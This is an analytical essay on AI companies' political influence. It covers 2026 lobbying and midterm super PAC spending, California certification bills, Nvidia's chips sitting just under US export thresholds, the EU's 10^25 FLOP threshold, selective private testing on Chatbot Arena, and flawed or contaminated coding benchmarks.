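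A company can also use a sound technical point to support a self-serving policy. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For instance, a developer might tell a regulator that only its own engineers know how to test a new model for dangerous abilities, so the law should leave testing to the industry. The claim about its engineers may well be true, which makes the conclusion sound reasonable, but legislators could still require the tests and let someone outside the company decide what counts as a pass. Safety arguments can equally support strict laws, so they should not be dismissed as a lobbying tactic. The important question about a company's proposal is who would decide whether the company is safe enough.

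### Lobbying in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent record amounts on US lobbying. Nvidia spent $2.2 million, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, which relays The Verge's report on federal filings. Meta spent $5.9 million, about as much as the three combined and the most of any Big Tech company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

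OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Over nine months, OpenAI spent about $3.7 million and Anthropic about $5.6 million. Anthropic is known for supporting stricter AI rules, so a large lobbying budget is not in itself evidence that a company opposes regulation.

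These totals cover all of a company's federal lobbying, much of which may have little to do with AI safety. Nvidia, for example, discussed 6G networks. The sums are also small next to what is at stake, though low spending doesn't prove low influence.

The lobbying topics are more informative than the spending totals. Anthropic contacted Congress and the White House about export controls, children's online safety and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is intended to make developers cover their data centres' electricity costs. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, safety oversight, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information. But the topics don't show what position a company took. A company that lobbied on the electricity bill could have supported it, opposed it or wanted to change one definition.

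The antitrust protection the companies requested would let rival developers warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models without fear of prosecution. They could also use it to coordinate prices or delay products. A narrow exemption for safety information would allow the warnings and still forbid the collusion, so the exemption's wording would be better evidence of the companies' aims than the request itself.

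Some of the lobbying is an ordinary response to the government stopping a product. PYMNTS reports that companies wanted a say in federal rules on releasing new models after the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were trying both to deter regulation and to win an industrial policy that supports them. Looking only at how companies respond to safety laws makes it easy to miss the second aim.

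### Money in the 2026 elections

In early 2024, only four of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed called donations and gifts an important channel of influence in AI. A fifth correctly predicted that they were likely to become one.

Most of the new money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future, which supports light regulation, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which supports stricter rules, followed a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

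Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The total combines gifts to opposing sides, so it can't measure how much the industry spent against regulation. It also measures donations rather than election spending. Sledge notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not be used for elections.

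Other totals differ mostly because they count different things. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* gives $294 million, but this includes cryptocurrency and online betting companies. The Nation (2026) reported in May that 14 super PACs funded by AI and crypto companies had raised over $321 million. For the two rival AI networks alone, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own figures, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company but has many other interests, spent more than $445 million. Including his spending would more than triple the Campaign Legal Center's total, and it is unclear whether it belongs there.

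Federal totals also exclude spending on state politics. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a PAC backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, where Meta owns data centres and officials have clashed over whether to regulate them.

Sledge found from federal records that the two AI networks put $50.7 million into congressional primaries, and over $20 million of it went into a single race in New York. In that race, Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, was running for the Democratic nomination. Some other notable races appear below. The New York figures are from NDTV Profit, and the rest are from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

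| Race | Spending by AI-focused groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th district (Democratic primary) | $8 million against Bores, $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
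| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

Bores lost in New York even though Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Money alone therefore did not decide the race, though Leading the Future's supporters could cite his loss as proof that money can end the career of a politician who regulates AI.

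The results elsewhere are just as hard to interpret. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). But Leading the Future spread its money widely, and many of its candidates held safe seats. White describes a strategy of giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners, which can buy goodwill and makes the group's record look better. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

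The industry's record in competitive races looks bad. White found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve to produce a result, and that the PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race, so the total is a poor guide to AI spending. White counts one of the other three races as mixed and two as successes, including Manny Rutinel's win in Colorado. Rutinel is an architect of that state's AI law and had Public First's help, so Leading the Future probably wouldn't count his win as a success.

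The country also swung to the Democrats, who won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes voter anger over data centres as one cause. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Graham and Collins might have lost with or without AI money, and nobody can say what the margins would have been if the groups had not spent anything. The results fit the idea that companies struggle once the public pays attention to an issue, but they are very weak evidence about influence over technical provisions that voters never hear about.

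Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee donors the policy they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. If both politicians keep their word, the donors will have backed candidates who work against their aims.

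Donors might still get what they want, because blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. Legislators' fear of being targeted could also help them. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It is known to have spent only about $54 million. A legislator who had watched the attack on Bores might quietly drop an AI bill to avoid the same treatment, and no spending record would show it. Or the legislator might look at the November results and conclude that voters are a greater threat than donors. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects legislators to worry more about voters.

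Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after the Bores race because OpenAI employees strongly objected. At companies that depend on a small number of highly sought-after engineers, staff may limit the company's political activity more than any campaign finance law does.

### Two California bills

The text of the bills a company backs can show more about what it wants than its donations can. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders funded opposing sides in the midterms, both backed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills about outside checks on AI.

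SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state register that AI auditors would have to join before carrying out audits that state law requires. The public could report auditors for misconduct.

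Developers have a reason to like the first idea. Suppose a company expects to pay $100 million a year in damages, and a $5 million certificate would halve that. If the model causes as much harm as before, the company is $45 million better off and the people it harms are $50 million worse off. The public gains only if certifiers require enough extra safety to make up for the lost compensation. Developers would also have a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, so the scheme's value would depend on how strictly the state supervised certifiers.

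There is also a decent argument for giving legal protection to developers that earn a demanding certificate. Courts are slow and judges know little about AI, so a developer today may not know what it must do to count as careful. With a certificate, it would know before anyone got hurt, and the promise of legal protection might persuade companies to accept checks they would otherwise refuse.

AB 1405 offers developers much less. Its duties fall mainly on auditors, and a register protects no one from lawsuits. Large developers might benefit if audits became a mark of trust that smaller rivals couldn't afford, but honest audits would also help customers and the public. Developers' support for the bill is weak evidence of public spirit, because it would burden them so little. The support is also weak evidence of capture, because it is hard to see what they would be taking from anyone.

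Companies' support for SB 813 would tell us more about their motives if we knew whether they would have backed certification without the legal protection. A company that wanted safer AI might still have backed it, while one that mainly wanted the protection would not. We can't tell which is true from public endorsements, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

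### When AI companies oppose each other

The midterms are evidence that the AI industry is not a single lobby for weak rules. The network that wanted stricter rules reported spending more than its rival, and it helped elect two authors of state AI laws, Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener. This suggests that Anthropic and its allies were not only trying to keep regulators away.

Besides how strict the rules should be, a central question dividing the two sides is whether Congress should pass one national system that overrides state laws, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains. Saying that a company "supports regulation" can therefore mislead. If a weak federal law cancelled several strong state laws, companies would have fewer duties than they have now, yet a company that had campaigned for that law could truthfully say it had campaigned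 for national AI regulation.

Companies can compete for influence without the public being represented. Technology money largely funds both networks, and NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI". A legislator who hears mostly from them may hear plenty of debate about how to regulate AI companies but little about ideas that neither network likes, such as halting the construction of data centres. Among other groups, Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates, who both lost. That amount is tiny compared with what the two large networks spend.

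A company can also benefit financially from supporting stricter rules. One expert told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, since it then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. This could apply to Anthropic, which already had its own safety policy. But a company that sincerely believed AI was dangerous would also adopt strict practices first and then ask the government to impose them on everyone, so this behaviour doesn't reveal the company's motive. The details of a bill are better evidence, because self-interest is a less likely explanation for a company's support if the bill would force it to do something new and expensive.

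People who accuse others of capture have interests as well. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies and investors are sincere when they make this accusation, and give Andreessen Horowitz as an example. The firm invests in AI companies that strict laws might burden, and warning of regulatory capture is much more appealing than objecting to the expense. Campaigners also have reasons to emphasise the problem. The Campaign Legal Center uses the AI industry as a case study in its argument for ending unlimited election spending. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the midterm results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation, although much of his group's money came from the same industry.

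The accusations could still be true. An investor with a stake in Anthropic's smaller rivals may be right that a licensing law would protect Anthropic from them. But the law might be worth having if it prevented enough harm, regardless of the investor's stake.

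## How companies have behaved around legal thresholds and public rankings

When a rule or ranking depends on a number, outsiders can compare that number with what companies sell, train or publish. Lobbying records mostly show what companies asked for, while this comparison shows what they did, though not why. A company that sells a chip just below a legal limit may be trying to defeat the rule or simply trying to obey it.

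### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The stated purpose was to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022).

The rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performed 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scored exactly 4,800. Anyone exporting a chip covered by the rule needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

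A manufacturer could therefore escape the rule by lowering either figure. Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data at 600 GB/s, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, that was limited to 400 GB/s. ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, citing Reuters, reported that roughly $400 million in Chinese sales was at stake in one quarter. Nvidia also made the H800, a cut-down version of its newer H100, and Intel later adapted its Gaudi 2 chip, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export*.

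In October 2023 the government changed the test to cover any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, regardless of its connection speed. The new rule also covered chips that scored at least 1,600 if their performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was 5.92 or more. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density test would cover the A800 and H800 and stop buyers from combining smaller chips to match a restricted one.

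The new score was partly a response to complaints that nobody had defined an "operation". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials agreed that the old calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with a more exact one. The same document applied a presumption of refusal to many buyers outside China whose ultimate parent company was Chinese. Like the affiliate clause in the invented profit rule, this stops a Chinese company from escaping the limit by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

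A lower tier of the 2023 rule covered some weaker chips, and Nvidia's next design, the H20, fell just below it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* reported that the H20 could perform 296 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by 8 bits per operation gives a score of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 limit.

| Chip | Relevant limit | Chip's figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Connection speed of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
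| H20 (2023) | Score of 2,400, if density is at least 1.6 | 2,368 |
| H20 (2023) | Density of 3.2, if the score is at least 1,600 | 2.9 |

The H100 was almost seven times as fast as the H20 at raw arithmetic, but the H20 was better at some jobs. It had 96 gigabytes of memory, which it could read at 4,000 GB/s. Reading memory quickly matters a great deal in inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, judged one of Nvidia's new chips for China to be over 20% faster than the H100 at inference with language models.

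The government had also dropped its old limit on connection speed, as the National Law Review explained. In one reply to a comment, officials said the limit remained, but it does not appear among the new thresholds. According to unverified specifications in Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*, the H20 had a connection speed of 900 GB/s, more than twice the A800's. The 2023 rule thus closed one gap but allowed Nvidia to improve a feature that the previous rule had restricted.

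### A higher limit in 2026

In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of licences for chips that score below 21,000 and have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The score limit is almost nine times the H20's score. The policy also takes account of memory bandwidth, which the 2023 tests ignored.

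Exporters still need a licence, which requires an independent laboratory in the US to test the chips before export and the Chinese buyer to have procedures for screening its own customers. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still refuse, by default, applications to send the same chips to China from other countries.

The official reasons had changed too. In 2022 officials emphasised keeping powerful chips away from China's armed forces. In 2026 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The government also has a financial reason to approve sales, because President Trump announced in December 2025 that it would allow them in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reports.

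### Was Nvidia gaming the rules?

Nvidia has a good defence. A numerical limit defines what companies may sell, and officials could have chosen a lower one. A threshold was also a strange choice if the government wanted to stop China from buying any useful AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself observed in 2023 that compliance programmes are designed to follow the rules "as they are written", and said it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible.

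The A800's slower connections also made it a worse product. An analyst quoted by ETCentric called them a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. The redesign therefore achieved part of what officials wanted, although they later decided it was not enough.

On the other hand, the H20 was so close to the limit that Nvidia is unlikely to have chosen the figure for engineering reasons alone. Nvidia kept a large market, and its customers got a chip that was very good at inference. Since military planning and surveillance involve running models as well as training them, these sales plausibly defeated part of the limit's original purpose.

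By the definition used so far, the redesigns had an element of gaming, but they were also lawful compliance. The evidence shows fairly clearly that officials had chosen poor measures, but it does not show that Nvidia misled anyone. The 2026 policy makes it harder to accuse Nvidia of defeating the government's purpose, because the government went on to consider licences for much stronger chips.

### Europe's compute threshold

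The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold for a different purpose, to help identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". This means a risk of large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Freshfields, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers of models in this category have extra duties to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

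For a standard language model, a rough estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

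6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 4% below the line. With 8.34 trillion tokens it would be just above. A developer that had planned to use the larger amount could leave out 4% of the data, probably lose very little quality and avoid the presumption.

The European Commission (2025) also sets out a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips, their maximum speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose a developer trains a model for 28 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, the total is about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If they achieve 42%, it is about 10.2 × 10^24, which is above the threshold. A developer close to the threshold therefore has a reason to favour the lower estimate. Its discretion is limited, because a developer that notifies the Commission must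 supply both its estimate and its method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

Splitting the training into stages doesn't keep a developer under the threshold, because the threshold applies to the total computation. According to the Act's preamble, the total includes the initial training, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning, as long as the work is meant to improve the model before release. If the developer in the first example used another 5 × 10^23 FLOP to teach its model to reason, the total would rise to 1.01 × 10^25. Operations that the model performs for customers after release don't count towards the total.

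When a different company modifies the model, the Commission's main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If it did, the second company generally becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties of its own. If the original model poses systemic risk and its training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

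The one-third test may leave a gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2.9 × 10^24. Their combined total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the modification used slightly less than a third of the original compute, so the test alone would not make the second company a provider. The gap may not matter much yet. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach one third. The Commission also decides case by case whether a modification has changed a model significantly.

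A developer can't rely on staying below 10^25 either. The Commission may designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria listed in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input the model handles. The Commission can also change the threshold. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

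The EU has therefore combined a precise rule with a broad standard, so developers gain less by stopping just short of the threshold. American officials had to write new regulations to deal with the A800, whereas the Commission could deal with a single evasive developer by designating its model. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, and a developer below the threshold has less reason to draw attention to it.

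Neither the guidelines nor these legal commentaries identify a developer that deliberately stayed below 10^25 FLOP, so deliberate avoidance is a reasonable but unproven prediction. A model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP wouldn't prove it, because a developer may choose a smaller model to save money or give customers faster answers. Internal documents that discussed the threshold would be much better evidence, as would a training run that stopped just below it while the model was still improving quickly. The leading developers have a strong reason not to stop below the threshold, since less training usually means a weaker model.

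### The best of 27 models

A high place in public rankings can bring a company customers, investors and press coverage. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, became one of the most influential rankings. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, which are supposed to show which models people prefer. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

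Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had ten private models on the site between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

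Testing many versions of a model can raise a published score even if the versions are all equally good. Each version's score depends partly on luck, such as which visitors happen to vote. The typical size of this error is called the standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single score has only a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors too high. With 27 independent scores, the chance that at least one is that far too high is 1 − 0.977^27, or nearly half.

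The average boost from publishing the highest score takes one more step. For the highest error to equal z, one of the 27 errors must equal z and the other 26 must be lower. Averaging over all possible values gives

∫ 27 z φ(z) Φ(z)^26 dz ≈ 2.0,

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the chance that a single error falls below z. On average, then, the best of 27 equally good models appears to be about two standard errors better than it really is.

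The scores in one experiment by Singh and colleagues had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 10 points, so publishing only the best of 27 scores would add about 20 points. Twenty points is a small difference in quality, but it can change a model's rank. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them.

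LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these two scores had overlapping margins of error and that the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can discard its unlucky scores benefits from ordinary noise.

The operators were right to question the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that testing ten versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in their main text they report that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assume. In its own analysis, it found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. More votes mean smaller errors, and votes cast after release dilute any lucky gain from testing. If a model gets 3,000 votes in testing and 9,000 afterwards, only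 about a quarter of the boost remains, or less than three points.

The calculation also assumes that the versions are equally good and their errors independent. The boost is smaller if the versions share some errors. If some versions are better than others, choosing the highest-scoring one partly means choosing a model that people like more, which is a legitimate reason to test several. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so they couldn't work out how much Meta had gained by choosing among them.

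The clearest case of gaming in the Arena evidence is a separate incident involving Meta. The Llama 4 model it entered in the ranking was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters, and differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the ranking's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the downloadable version and tightened their policy. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and the operators described the problem as a difference over how to interpret their rules. Even so, anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the ranking was relying on a different model's score.

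### Who gets to learn from the votes

Developers also gain from the ranking because they can see what visitors ask. According to Singh and colleagues, OpenAI received about 20.4% of the data and Google about 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Developers could increase their share by testing more versions, but it also depended on how often the site's operators chose to show each model. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

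The researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data to find out whether the Arena data was useful. The copy trained without Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time on a test made from Arena questions, while the copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. On a general knowledge test, the second copy scored slightly lower than the first, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. The Arena data had evidently improved the model's answers to Arena-style questions without making it better in general.

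LMArena objected that this test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not live human voters. The experiment is still good evidence that access to the data can help, though it is a poor guide to how many points that access adds on the site. It also doesn't show that Google or OpenAI trained on the data in this way.

Some of the disagreement was about which models count as open. The operators put the open models' share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately. The two groups add up to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

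The two sides also disagreed about whether all developers had equal access to private testing. The operators said that their policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Many of the researchers who wrote the paper worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they say they learned of the practice only after asking about it in November 2024. Even a policy open to every developer can favour companies that know about it and have as many as 27 versions to test. The operators had their own reason to defend the service, which relied on large developers to supply models.

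The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under its April policy (Arena, 2026), a model tested privately before release has only a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped using 205 models and officially listed only 47. A developer that wants a ranking for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release.

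The fresh votes deal with much of the statistical problem, and the written confirmation deals with the Llama 4 problem. But Arena did not adopt the researchers' first recommendation, which was to publish every private score. Developers may still test several versions privately, see the results and receive conversation data from the tests, so the data advantage remains. Outsiders still can't see how many versions a company rejected.

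### When the test itself is wrong

A test score can be misleading even if no one gamed the test. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard test of AI coding. It has 500 problems taken from real open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its code passes tests that the model cannot see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

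The most common fault was a test that rejected correct answers. One problem's hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Faults like these make good models look worse, so it is hard to see what a developer would gain by creating them.

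Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the problems or answers during training, has the opposite effect. OpenAI used one model to question three others, and all three (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced details of some problems or answers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The contamination was probably accidental, because the problems came from public code that many developers use for training. The same sign appeared in models from three competing companies, which fits an accident better than a trick by one of them, but the audit could not rule out that somebody had included the answers on purpose.

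OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. An automated review with human checks found faults in 200 of its 731 public tasks (27.4%), while a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI therefore withdrew the recommendation. By then the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even on the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some faulty ones. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether it did so by guessing a missing requirement, remembering an answer or satisfying a test that was too lenient.

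OpenAI has an interest in which coding tests people trust, but its findings are more believable because they count against its own model and it publicly reversed its advice a few months later. Other researchers would still need to repeat the audits to check its judgements about individual tasks.

One way to tell gaming from accident is to ask what a company knew when it published a score. Suppose a developer announces a record result in January and discovers in February that its model had memorised some of the test answers. The announcement was an honest mistake. If the developer still uses the result to win customers in March without mentioning the problem, it is knowingly taking advantage of a faulty test.

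## Case histories of promises that companies can rewrite

Unlike a law or a public ranking, a company's promises are usually under its own control, so it may be able to change them once they become burdensome. OpenAI promised in 2019 to limit its investors' profits and removed the limit in 2025. Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, then dropped the promise in 2026. Both companies gave serious reasons, but each change helps the company most in the situation the promise was meant for.

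### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory that aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as OpenAI (2024) later recalled. In 2018 it published a charter stating that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the charter, OpenAI also says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society.

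Donors had given OpenAI $137 million in cash, but by 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion to stay at the cutting edge. It therefore set up a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, with a profit cap, which limits investors' returns and sends any excess to a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first investors at 100 times what they put in, and the rest would go to the non-profit. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the non-profit.

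OpenAI announced that it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and that board members with a financial stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But in the same announcement, it said it might update the structure as the world changed, and it named nobody outside the company who would have to consent.

The 100-times cap applied only to the first round. Later investors would have different caps, as Fortune (2019) reported, and OpenAI negotiated them one by one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the first investors' cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. Even while the cap existed, outsiders couldn't work out how much the non-profit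 might receive, because that depended on private contracts.

### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors would hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The corporation would run the business, and the non-profit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in health, education and science.

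Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded non-profit would give the corporation too much freedom to become a "normal company" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024). The campaign Not For Private Gain objected that the non-profit's work would have no explicit connection to AI safety.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI (2025) announced that its non-profit would stay in control, but that it would still remove the cap on investors' returns.

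OpenAI's best argument for restructuring was that it needed the money. Its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that many potential investors had declined because OpenAI couldn't offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had required OpenAI to change its structure soon. Rivals were spending heavily, and Google planned to put $75 billion into AI that year. If OpenAI had fallen too far behind to make large profits, the non-profit's right to everything above the cap would have been worth nothing.

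The lawyers were trying to persuade a regulator, and outsiders can't check what the investors would have accepted. An investor has a reason to demand the removal of a cap even if it would have invested with the cap in place.

Altman also wrote that the cap made sense when one AGI developer looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good ones. This second reason is less convincing. If competition keeps profits modest, investors will rarely reach a cap of 100 times their money, so keeping it would cost them little. The cap would limit their returns as OpenAI intended if one company did come to dominate. Altman's argument works better for later investors with single-digit caps, which they could reach if the company were an ordinary success.

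### Who gets the money above the cap

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All share in any gains in proportion to their holdings.

The effect on the Foundation depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The real total of the old caps is not public, but suppose they added up to $300 billion for all investors and employees. Under the old rules, the first $300 billion would go to them and the rest to the non-profit. Under the new rules, the Foundation gets 26% of everything.

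| Total that OpenAI ever pays out | Non-profit's share with the cap | Foundation's share without it |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

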